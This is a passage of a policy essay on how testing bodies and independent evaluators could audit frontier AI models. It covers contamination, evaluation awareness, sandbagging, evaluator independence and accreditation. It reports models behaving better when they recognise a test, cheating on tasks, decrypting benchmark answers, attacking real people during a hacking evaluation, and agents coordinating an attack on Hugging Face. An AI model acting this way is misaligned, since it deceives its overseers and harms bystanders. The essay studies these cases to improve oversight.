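| New wording in the system prompt | The developer repeats a short automated test the same day |
| A new tool, such as email | Testers repeat the tests that the tool could affect |
| A new or weaker filter | Testers attack the safeguards again |
| A new model | Testers carry out a full evaluation before release |
| A serious incident | The certifier suspends the finding and investigates |
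| A better way to bring out the model's abilities | Testers repeat the capability tests on the same model |

This depends on the developer reporting changes honestly and on a sensible threshold for reporting. If Anthropic had to notify a certifier of every prompt edit, the certifier would soon stop reading the notices. It would be better for the certifier to approve small edits in advance, provided that the developer reports any short test whose score falls outside agreed limits. The certifier could repeat some of the short tests without warning.

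Brundage and colleagues propose a similar combination for frontier audits, because they think a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture periodically, review major releases and incidents when they happen, and use software to monitor settings that change often. Each finding would list the assumptions behind it and lapse automatically if any of them stopped being true.

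An incident in 2026 showed why a scheme needs triggers as well as scheduled tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI used the failures to write new evaluations. It also suspended access, which it could do because it still controlled the model, unlike a developer that has published the weights.

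### Test questions wear out

A public benchmark becomes less useful once models have access to its answers, a problem called contamination. The answers can enter the training data, or a model with internet access can find them during the test.

BrowseComp tests how well a model finds obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised the benchmark and decrypted the answers. A correct answer in those cases did not show that the model could do the research. The answers have also leaked through academic papers, blog posts and discussions of software, so a model can come across them in its search results.

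Suppose a model can solve half of 200 tasks on its own, but its training data included the answers to 40 of them and it gets all of those right. It solves 80 of the other 160, so its score is 60% instead of 50%. Repeating the test won't reveal the error, because the model will get the same 40 tasks right again. Keller and colleagues list two related questions as still open at CAISI: how to measure the overlap between training and test data, and how publishing a benchmark affects later tests.

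A benchmark also stops being useful when models get nearly everything right, which evaluators call saturation. In the simulated company network that Kimi K3 attacked in July 2026, the most capable American models already reached step 28.5 of 32 on average, so even a far better attacker could add only 3.5 steps. The network would still be useful for testing weaker models, but not for measuring how much the best ones improve next year.

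Testers usually counter contamination with blind or held-back questions, as NIST does in its blind testbed. These questions can also show when public scores overstate a model's ability. CAISI's partly unpublished benchmarks showed this for DeepSeek V4 Pro, although contamination is only one possible explanation for the difference in scores.

Keeping test questions secret takes a lot of expert time. If a tester sends the questions to a model on the developer's servers, the developer could keep a copy, so the questions may be secret only until their first use. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 hard tasks and replaces a quarter of them after each of five releases a year. If each new task takes an expert two days to write, the replacements would take 2,500 working days a year, or about 11 full-time experts for one subject. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the questions.

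Even a completely new question may still look like a test.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under test, was rare in early 2025. Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, says in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 raised the possibility unprompted in perhaps 1–2% of cases. The talk also includes a later measurement of 20.6%.

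The rates for the newest models are much higher. Britain's AI Security Institute found before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one test, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). The institute's own *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) warns that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute expected, according to the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

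A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it. Anthropic tried to measure the third for Mythos 5.2. According to its system card, the safety report published with the model, awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored it.

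*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes these figures and objects that Anthropic hardly estimates the size or direction of the change in behaviour. This omission is serious because the safety results could still hold if the model only became more polite, but not if it stopped doing something dangerous.

Suppose an evaluator runs a test 500 times and never sees dangerous behaviour. If every run is good evidence, the true rate is below 0.6% with 95% confidence. But if the model considered whether it was being tested in 96% of the runs, and the evaluator discards those, only 20 are left and the upper limit rises to 14%. Discarding so many runs is probably too strict, but keeping them all requires evidence that the model would have behaved the same way in real use.

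A tester can't correct for awareness by subtracting a fixed amount either, because awareness can raise or lower scores. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites studies that link it to more refusals and inflated safety scores. By contrast, in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found that all six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in safety tests than in similar real work. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted the success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

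A small outside experiment on Anthropic's models got a different result. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports how often models cheated by taking a forbidden shortcut in a task designed to tempt them. When the prompt included a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative. The result is still compatible with OpenAI's finding that the apparent purpose matters most, because the added line named what the benchmark measured.

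In the same experiments, Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of the environments built as traps, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring rule. A laboratory that used only the traps would have thought the model far more honest than it was.

A correction that worked for one generation of models may be wrong for the next. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few months.

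### Silence, good behaviour and bad behaviour

Evaluators have reason not to rely on runs in which a model doesn't mention a test, since its silence looks like poor evidence that it hasn't noticed. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a simple classifier from the internal activity of six open models. In each model, it could distinguish test prompts from ordinary conversations better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the classifier's scores hardly matched what the models wrote. The models were fairly small, and the classifier might partly have picked up the style of benchmark questions.

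Heidari and colleagues also cite an outside evaluator that refused to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. A calibration laboratory should likewise refuse to issue a certificate if its reference thermometer is broken.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. The paper investigates a hacking evaluation at UK AISI in July 2026, during which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. The researchers recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model frequently decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also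 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

An example with invented figures shows how test recognition affects passes and failures differently. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and a safe model passes the test 99% of the time. An unsafe model passes 30% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test and 90% if it does. Without recognition, a pass raises the probability that the model is safe from 50% to 77%. With recognition, a pass raises it only to 52%, but a failure still raises the probability that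 the model is unsafe to 91%.

OpenAI's results give some reason for caution about that last figure. If safe models also fail more often because they misunderstand the purpose of a test, a failure is weaker evidence that a model is unsafe, and the evaluator should find out why the model failed.

### A failed attempt gives only a lower bound

Capability tests had a related problem long before models recognised them. An engineer measures the strength of a steel bar by pulling it until it breaks. If the bar breaks at 52 kilonewtons on a machine that could have pulled harder, its strength is about 52. But if the machine's grip slips at 40, the engineer learns only that the bar can bear at least 40.

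When a model fails to break into a test network, the evaluator often can't tell why. The model might lack the skill, or the evaluator might have given it a poor prompt or the wrong tools. O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness* that a model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers now consider this possibility in their own reports. For example, the assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

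Evaluators can improve their elicitation in steps and measure the score after each one. Suppose a model solves 40% of hacking tasks with a basic prompt, 52% with better tools, 58% with ten times the computing budget and 59% with a hundred times. More computing power evidently won't help much, but further training on similar tasks might still bring the score to 70%. A levelled-off score therefore doesn't prove that the evaluator has reached the model's limit.

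That limit can also rise after the test. People can do more with an unchanged model once somebody writes better software around it, whereas a steel bar doesn't get stronger when a laboratory buys a better machine. The table of changes therefore includes better elicitation.

Evaluators could add a margin to a model's score to allow for what they don't know, as engineers do with a safety factor. They could base it on how much older models' scores rose when stronger teams retested them. If the usual rise was 12 points, a new model that scored 55% would be treated as scoring 67% and would need the extra safeguards that its developer had promised above 65%. Past rises may be a poor guide to the next one, but evaluators who add no margin are assuming that the first team found everything the model can do.

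### What diesel cars taught the testers

Testing bodies have already encountered a product that recognised its test. For years, regulators measured car emissions on rollers in a laboratory, where each car followed a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected these conditions and turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

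The laboratories had measured the exhaust correctly, but Volkswagen's diesel cars emitted more on the road than in the laboratory. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by putting portable equipment in three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. One of the two Volkswagens emitted 15 to 35 times the limit. American regulators investigated, and Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had cheated.

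The EU was already preparing a road test, and from September 2017 new types of car had to pass one as well as the laboratory test. The trip takes 90 to 120 minutes on city streets, country roads and motorways. Traffic and weather differ each time, which makes it much harder to tailor software to the test but also makes the result less repeatable. The rules therefore allowed diesel cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre at first, and later 1.43 times. Car makers also had to tell the approval authorities about software that changes how the emission controls work.

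The comparison with AI is limited because Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models came to reason more about the situation, including its "meta" aspects, during training meant to improve their capabilities. European law already banned cheating software before the scandal, but such a ban would not be enough for AI.

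Checking an AI agent's decisions in real work, as Hsu and Arnesen did, is the closest equivalent to a road test. OpenAI has started to track the gap between decisions in real work and its test results. A testing body could ask other developers for the same comparison, with users' private data protected, and give a safety test less weight if the gap was wide.

This works for everyday behaviour but not for dangerous capabilities, because no responsible evaluator would let a model attack a working hospital to test it. Those tests have to run on a closed network. The evaluator can make the network as much like a real hospital's as possible, with ordinary staff accounts, old files and defenders on duty, but the model may still recognise the test.

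## Do these bodies have the access, staff and independence?

A testing body can compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real work only if the developer shows it both. In 2026 Anthropic began to give a few outsiders that much access, but it named no metrology institute or traditional certifier among them. Those institutes and certifiers would also need a bigger computing budget and different staff for such work. Their best argument for doing it is their independence, which depends on who chooses and pays them.

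### How much can an outsider see?

Access ranges from using the product as any customer does to working inside the company.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send prompts to the released product and read the answers | Whether a refusal comes from the model or a filter |
| Special version before release | Test the model with its filters off, while the developer can still delay the release | How the developer trained the model |
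| Internal documents and written answers | Check the developer's arguments against its evidence | Unfavourable evidence that the developer left out |
| Weights | Train the model further or study its internal activity | How the company uses the model, and who decides |
| Employee-like access | Follow training, read internal records and question staff | Whatever the company or its staff keep back |

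Having one kind of access doesn't guarantee the others. Anyone with enough computing power can run Kimi K3's published weights and try to train away its refusals, but the weights don't show how Moonshot decided to publish them. An auditor at a closed developer might read the minutes of every release decision without getting access to the weights.

Short deadlines can also weaken an evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers limit what evaluators learn about a model and demand results at very short notice. An evaluator with full access for three days may have to skip better tools and repeated runs that would show what the model can do.

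In late 2025 most outside evaluators worked at or near the top row of the table. METR was an exception. In October 2025 it reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, using drafts with and without the passages Anthropic intended to remove before publication (METR, 2025). METR asked for more evidence, which Anthropic supplied in writing and in conversation, and both organisations revised their documents several times. The review was a real check on Anthropic's reasoning, but METR still depended on Anthropic to produce the evidence. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that the best current practice reached the lowest of their four levels of assurance, and that the top two were not yet feasible.

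Access to internal documents continued in 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February risk report, drew on a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages missing from the report's public version.

### Evaluators with a desk at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to embed independent evaluators in their companies, with access similar to an employee's. Kalkar and colleagues attribute these promises to public and political pressure. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says the company also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. It reports that a METR team had started work and that early talks were under way with Hugging Face, which hosts open models. It also names as evaluators Accenture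 and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR's six-person team company equipment and office space. Embedded evaluators can watch a model during training and talk to the people training it. They have some chance of hearing from staff about a safety test that went badly but was left out of the risk report, whereas an outside reviewer who receives only the finished report has almost none. But six people cannot follow everything at a frontier developer, and after a year in the same office they may find it harder to criticise their hosts.

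It is less clear how freely these bodies can publish. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that METR can publish its conclusions without a company veto. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. Both accounts can be true if Anthropic can require passages to be removed but cannot block a report. In that case, METR's freedom to publish depends largely on who decides what counts as sensitive. Instructions for an attack should stay out of a public report, but a developer could also call a safeguard's failure sensitive simply because it is embarrassing.

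Kalkar and colleagues think tensions over publication threaten the independence of embedded evaluation. They want an outside arbitrator to settle disputes over access. They would also let evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a formal result, so that a company gains nothing by withholding information. As a simpler safeguard, the evaluator could state publicly whether the redacted passages would change a reader's conclusion. METR did something similar in 2025, when it judged Anthropic's redactions justified on balance.

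### Accenture as evaluator and customer

The consulting company Accenture was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic announced. Its AI business, Faculty, will attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic's share would average $200 million a year, about two and a half times the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. No metrology institute or certifier has comparable funding for frontier AI.

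Anthropic will pay for the work directly. It says pooled or government funding would be better but that neither exists yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). There are also no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or must report.

Accenture's commercial ties to Anthropic are probably a more serious conflict of interest than the fee. Stanciuc notes that Accenture has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The two companies also sell together. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff (Anthropic, 2025). If Accenture's evaluators found Claude unsafe for business use, they would damage a product their colleagues were selling to clients.

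Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but its evaluators would still face tension with its sales department. In its favour, Accenture knows how businesses use AI, knowledge that a laboratory testing bare models lacks.

### What one inquiry cost

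In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

The investigators used about $400,000 worth of tokens, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). The model they used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. One practical reason to use it is that a strong model can read far more logs than three people can. But a related model might overlook the same things or judge the agents' behaviour too kindly, so the investigators would need to check a sample of its conclusions by hand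 or with another company's model.

At $1.30 to the pound, $400,000 is about 12% of what NPL receives in a year for its new AI centre. At $1.15 to the euro, it is 30% of LNE's 2024 income from AI research contracts, so three such inquiries would have used up most of that income, not counting salaries. Either institute could afford an inquiry if the developer supplied the credits, but the investigation would then depend on the developer's goodwill.

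The specialists have more money than their size suggests. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, more than LNE's entire turnover in 2024. Donors may spread those commitments over several years, whereas LNE has to earn or win its income every year. But METR can spend its money on frontier AI, while LNE's also has to cover unrelated work such as breathalysers.

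Access also creates security risks. In March 2026 attackers stole a METR API key for public AI models and ran up $600,000 in charges. Nobody noticed for weeks, and METR was not paying for the credits (Woollacott, 2026, *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*). METR believes that neither this theft nor a later probe of its systems exposed sensitive information. A thief who stole an unreleased model's weights from an evaluator could do much more harm, so a developer has good reason to ask about security before handing them over. Testing bodies are used to protecting customers' trade secrets, but foreign intelligence services are less interested in the design of a new pump than in model weights.

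### A small pool of evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues say that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' own staff. Stan reports that the EU appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026. But experts who advise regulators don't necessarily have the time or practical skill to run a difficult hacking test.

LNE shows how hard it is for a public testing body to compete for such people. De Mercey and Pillet, the French government inspectors, call recruiting and keeping staff its main management challenge. LNE hired 49 people on permanent contracts in 2024. The state limits how fast its average pay can rise, although LNE earns most of its own income. LNE says its increases are near the bottom of the range for comparable public bodies. A year-end bonus averages 5% of annual pay, and managers and sales staff can earn up to 15% more for meeting targets. The inspectors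 call the bonus scheme obsolete because it works much like promotion by seniority.

These limits make it harder for LNE to hire experts in bringing out a model's dangerous abilities, because those experts can work for the company that makes the model. The limits would hardly matter for hiring thermometer specialists, who have few employers to choose from. Higher salaries would help LNE compete, and so would the chance to test the newest models, for which LNE would need access to them.

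The older bodies have some of the skills that frontier evaluation needs. Kalkar and colleagues want teams that can interview people, analyse risks and understand the field where the AI will be used, as well as attack a model. A TÜV inspector who has spent 20 years asking plant managers hard questions could help review a developer's release decisions, but would still need a colleague who understands training runs.

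### Social ties and client fees

Some White House officials and AI executives say the specialist evaluators are too close to the people they check, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). Critics also point to METR's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and in which many people worry about AI. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR.

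METR replies that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Other people in the field told Curi that AI research has always been a small community, and that people from the laboratories are well suited to evaluating models. The timing is evidence against the suggestion that the family tie affected this inquiry through the board seat, but not against the broader worry that evaluators and developers think alike. METR has also received help from developers through the free credits, even though it doesn't take their money.

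The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of third-party assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. Kalkar and colleagues, who draw on this work, fear a "monoculture" in which evaluators and developers share the same ideas about which risks matter. Two evaluators might, for example, both test a model for bioweapons risks but overlook how it affects job applicants.

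Traditional testing bodies have few such ties, since an engineer who certifies lifts is unlikely to share a house with an AI researcher. The standards for certifiers and laboratories also require impartiality, and customers or injured people can sometimes sue a careless certifier. These are advantages, but the bodies have few ties partly because they have done so little frontier work. If TÜV companies hired former AI researchers, they would bring in some of the same friendships.

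The certifiers' own weakness is that the client usually chooses and pays them. Suppose a certifier makes €100,000 a year from a client and expects to keep it for five years. If refusing a certificate means losing the client, refusal costs the certifier €500,000. If wrongly issuing one carries a 2% chance of €10 million in damages, the expected cost is only €200,000. Most certifiers have professional pride and a reputation to protect, so they do not decide this way, but they have a financial incentive to issue the certificate wrongly unless the chance of paying those damages exceeds 5%.

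Publicly owned bodies also face commercial pressure. LNE pays some of its managers and sales staff bonuses that depend on profit margins. Its ethics committee advises the managing director, and the inspectors recommended that the committee report to the board of directors instead. This would be sensible, because a committee that handles conflicts of interest should be able to question a profitable contract without asking the person responsible for profits.

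### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland was the notified body for the implants. Inspectors from the French regulator discovered the fraud in March 2010. By then, an estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. A French criminal court sentenced the company's founder to four years in prison in 2013.

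TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, and told PIP in advance each time. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the visits. The auditors never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested. TÜV Rheinland has maintained that PIP deceived it as well.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, and the case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. In February 2017 the court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply with the rules. It also ruled that national law governs when a careless notified body owes a patient damages.

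National courts then disagreed. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, it held that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients, and sent the case back to a lower court. In France, a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013. An appeal court reversed this in 2015, but the country's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018. The Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, after patients had waited more than a decade for a decision on its liability.

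The auditors mainly checked PIP's documents and quality procedures, though many patients must have assumed that somebody had checked the implants. PIP also chose and paid its certifier, but a certifier with no financial tie would have missed the unapproved silicone too if it had announced its visits and read the same papers. An auditor who compared purchases of the approved gel with the number of implants sold would have had a much better chance of catching it. The equivalent at a frontier developer is to compare the computing time the company used with the training runs and tests it disclosed, which requires access to internal records.

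The EU tightened its rules in response. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires notified bodies to conduct a surprise audit of each manufacturer at least once every five years and to test samples of its devices. Notified bodies also need liability insurance, and authorities had to approve them again under stricter criteria. Too few were ready in time. In 2023 the EU gave many older devices until 2027 or 2028 to get new certificates, partly to prevent shortages in hospitals. Governments that set strict requirements for AI evaluators could face similar delays.

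### The Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019 a dam holding waste from an iron mine collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. The mining company Vale owned the dam, and engineers at TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary had signed declarations in 2018 that it was stable.

In this case the engineers did examine the dam they certified. They calculated a safety factor of 1.09 against the wet waste suddenly flowing like a liquid, meaning that the material's strength exceeded the load on it by 9%. Specialists advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3. In the declaration, the engineers reduced this worrying number to a simple statement that the dam was stable. A public report giving both figures would have been harder for Vale or the authorities to ignore.

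In January 2020, Brazilian prosecutors charged 16 people from the two companies with homicide and both companies with environmental crimes. They alleged that Vale had replaced an earlier consultant whose results it disliked, and cited emails in which TÜV SÜD's engineers discussed pressure from Vale to sign. These allegations are not findings of guilt, and TÜV SÜD has denied legal responsibility for the collapse. In July 2019, a state court held Vale responsible for repairing the damage, and in 2021 Vale agreed to a settlement of 37.7 billion reais, but neither outcome established what TÜV SÜD owed the victims. Relatives of the dead also sued the German parent company in Munich.

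If the prosecutors are right, payment played a much larger part here than in the PIP case. A client that can replace engineers who refuse to sign can eventually find one who will. The people in the canteen had no contract with TÜV SÜD and no way to see its calculation, so they could neither choose a stricter engineer nor move somewhere safer. Most people at risk from a frontier model would be in the same position.

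Brazil banned the type of dam that had collapsed. An international standard for mine waste, published in August 2020, requires independent safety reviews. The same contractor cannot carry out two reviews in a row on the same site, and each contractor must confirm in writing that it has followed good practice on conflicts of interest. The mine's owner may still choose the reviewer.

### Changing who chooses and who pays

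Kalkar and colleagues propose that an administrator outside developers' control, instead of the company under assessment, should select the evaluators and pay them from a common fund of compulsory developer fees. They cite credit ratings as a warning. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that did not get the top rating for a package of mortgages could go to another agency.

If a common fund paid the certifier in the earlier example, refusing a certificate would no longer cost it €500,000. The fund would be small by the industry's standards. Suppose ten developers each need four evaluations a year at $1 million each. With a quarter added for administration and repeat tests, the fund would need $50 million a year. Anthropic's expected investment with Accenture would cover that amount four times over.

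The main drawback is political. Only a law can make every developer pay, and politicians could weaken the fund through the public body that would have to approve its budget. Companies could set up a voluntary fund sooner. Meta did this for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, by putting an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust. But the board relies on Meta to keep topping up the trust, so it is less independent over ten years than it is in individual decisions.

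Letting the administrator assign evaluators would stop developers from shopping around, but it takes time. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to submit plans, which a committee would judge on quality before comparing prices. A leading developer releases a new model about every two months, so a three-week selection would use up about a third of that time before testing began. The administrator could instead assign one evaluator to a developer for two years and then rotate. The evaluator would start quickly and know the company well by the second year, but its staff would also have more time to form friendships there.

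A ban on consulting would remove another reason to please the client. American law already stops financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want to bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to developers they assess. Some testing bodies would lose income, and LNE, for example, would have to decide whether helping a customer choose metrics counts as advice. There are so few evaluators that losing even two or three to consulting would be noticeable.

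The ban might not cover Accenture either, because Accenture's conflict of interest comes from using and selling Anthropic's product as well as from advising Anthropic. A useful rule would also have to cover joint sales and large purchases.

Brundage and colleagues also propose a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors. This addresses social ties more directly than any change to the fees, but people's knowledge of their former employer's models becomes outdated while they wait. The rule could let new auditors evaluate other developers' models straight away and keep them off their former employer's models until the waiting period ends.

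## Who should check the evaluators?

A common fund can remove an evaluator's reason to be lenient, but someone still has to check that the evaluator knows how to test a model for hacking ability before the fund hires it. Traditional testing institutions may be better suited to this job than to testing models themselves. UKAS already assesses laboratories, and NPL already compares other laboratories' reference cells with national standards. They also wouldn't need the developer access they lack, because they could use an open model as the test item. They would still need a few people who know how to bring out a model's abilities, because otherwise they couldn't recognise a good test.

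Applied research institutes and testing bodies could check evaluators in three ways. An accreditation body examines the organisation, a validation study examines the test method, and a proficiency test examines the results.

### Accreditation for a named kind of work

Accreditation always has a scope. A laboratory accredited to calibrate thermometers between 0 and 50 °C can't use its accreditation to sell certificates for furnace sensors at 1,000 °C. Kalkar and colleagues want the same rule for AI evaluators, so that an organisation approved to evaluate AI tutors in classrooms could not automatically assess cyber capabilities. If no single organisation had all the skills for a job, several could share it, with one of them accountable for the result.

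A scope for a frontier evaluator might be "success rates of AI agents in simulated attacks on company networks, with filters off". The assessors would watch the evaluator run such a test. They would also pick a score from a finished report and ask to see the logs of all the runs behind it. The logs could show that the evaluator had adjusted its prompts on the same tasks that produced the final score, which a reader of the report would probably miss.

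Kalkar and colleagues propose that the body that approves evaluators also recheck some of their evaluations after approval. It would choose some at random, some because their consequences are especially serious, and some because they drew credible complaints. An evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to do more testing at its own expense. Serious or repeated failures would bar it from new work. They model this on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, after Enron collapsed, to inspect the work of financial auditors.

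No scheme of this kind exists yet for people who test frontier models. ISO/IEC 42006 covers only certifiers of management systems.

### Checking the method as well as the tester

A competent laboratory can follow a bad method perfectly. American courts accepted bite-mark evidence for decades, for example, but in 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology found that the method was far from scientifically valid, a problem that better training for dentists would not have solved.

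Regulators in other fields ask for evidence about the method itself. Kalkar and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration wants data showing that a drug company's analytical procedures suit their purpose, and that nuclear regulators compare computer models of reactor accidents with experiments.

A hacking test could go through a similar process. Suppose an evaluator claims that any model scoring above 65% on a set of short tasks can break into a small company's network on its own. A measurement institute could run 12 open models on both the short tasks and a full simulated network. In a hypothetical result, five of the six models above 65% break in, and so does one of the six below. If the two tests were unrelated, a match at least this good would occur about 4% of the time, so the short test appears to measure something relevant. But the model that broke in despite scoring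 below 65% is a dangerous error, because the short test would miss a model that can break into networks. The institute might recommend a lower threshold and repeat the study when better models appear.

Kalkar and colleagues would have measurement institutes and academic laboratories run such studies and share their materials. Evaluators would justify their choice of method for each job and admit when no reliable method exists, and the approving body would judge whether the justification was good enough. NPL's government contract already includes helping companies validate new assurance products, so it could begin this work without a new mandate.

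### A proficiency test with eight laboratories

Open models are convenient for proficiency tests because every copy of a model's weights is identical, and a laboratory can confirm this in minutes. An organiser who sends out jars of contaminated water, by contrast, has to show that the jars are alike.

Suppose eight laboratories test the same open model on the same 200 hacking tasks. The organiser takes the median score, 60%, as the agreed value X, because one extreme result hardly moves a median. It sets σ, the spread it expects between competent laboratories, at 4 points. Each laboratory's score x then gives

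z = (x − X)/σ

By convention, a z-score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, one between 2 and 3 in either direction is a warning, and one beyond 3 in either direction should be investigated. One laboratory reports 74%, so its z-score is (74 − 60)/4 = 3.5. If errors are roughly normally distributed, a competent laboratory would report a result that far from the agreed value of 60% about once in 2,000 tests.

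With only eight laboratories, the agreed value is itself uncertain. A standard formula gives an uncertainty of 1.25σ/√n, which is 1.8 points here. Allowing for this lowers the z-score from 3.5 to 3.2, which still calls for an investigation. Organisers usually want this uncertainty below 0.3σ, which would take 18 laboratories, and it would be hard to find that many that can run a difficult hacking test.

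The investigator would first look for ordinary mistakes. The laboratory might have counted a task as solved if any one of several attempts succeeded, or its agent might have found the answers online. An automatic grader might have marked failed attempts as successes. But the laboratory might have written better software around the model and brought out abilities that the other seven laboratories missed.

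### When the outlier is the best tester

The agreed value is only the middle of the participants' results. For a thermometer, an organiser can check that value against a national standard. But if most of the laboratories test a model with weak prompts and tools, the agreed value will be too low, and the organiser will have no outside reference that could show the error.

Suppose the model can in fact solve 75% of the tasks when a skilled team works with it. The picture then reverses:

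| Laboratory's score | z against the agreed 60% | z against the true 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | −1.25 | −5.00 |
| 57% | −0.75 | −4.50 |
| 58% | −0.50 | −4.25 |
| 59% | −0.25 | −4.00 |
| 61% | 0.25 | −3.50 |
| 62% | 0.50 | −3.25 |
| 64% | 1.00 | −2.75 |
| 74% | 3.50 | −0.25 |

The one laboratory that failed was right. Six that passed comfortably should have been under investigation, and a seventh deserved a warning. An accreditation body that acted on the agreed value would punish the best tester and teach the others that it is safer to stop looking for hidden ability once their score resembles everyone else's. This could happen in practice. In the 2024 joint test of Llama by three government institutes, the American team got the highest score on one benchmark because it had put more work into its prompt.

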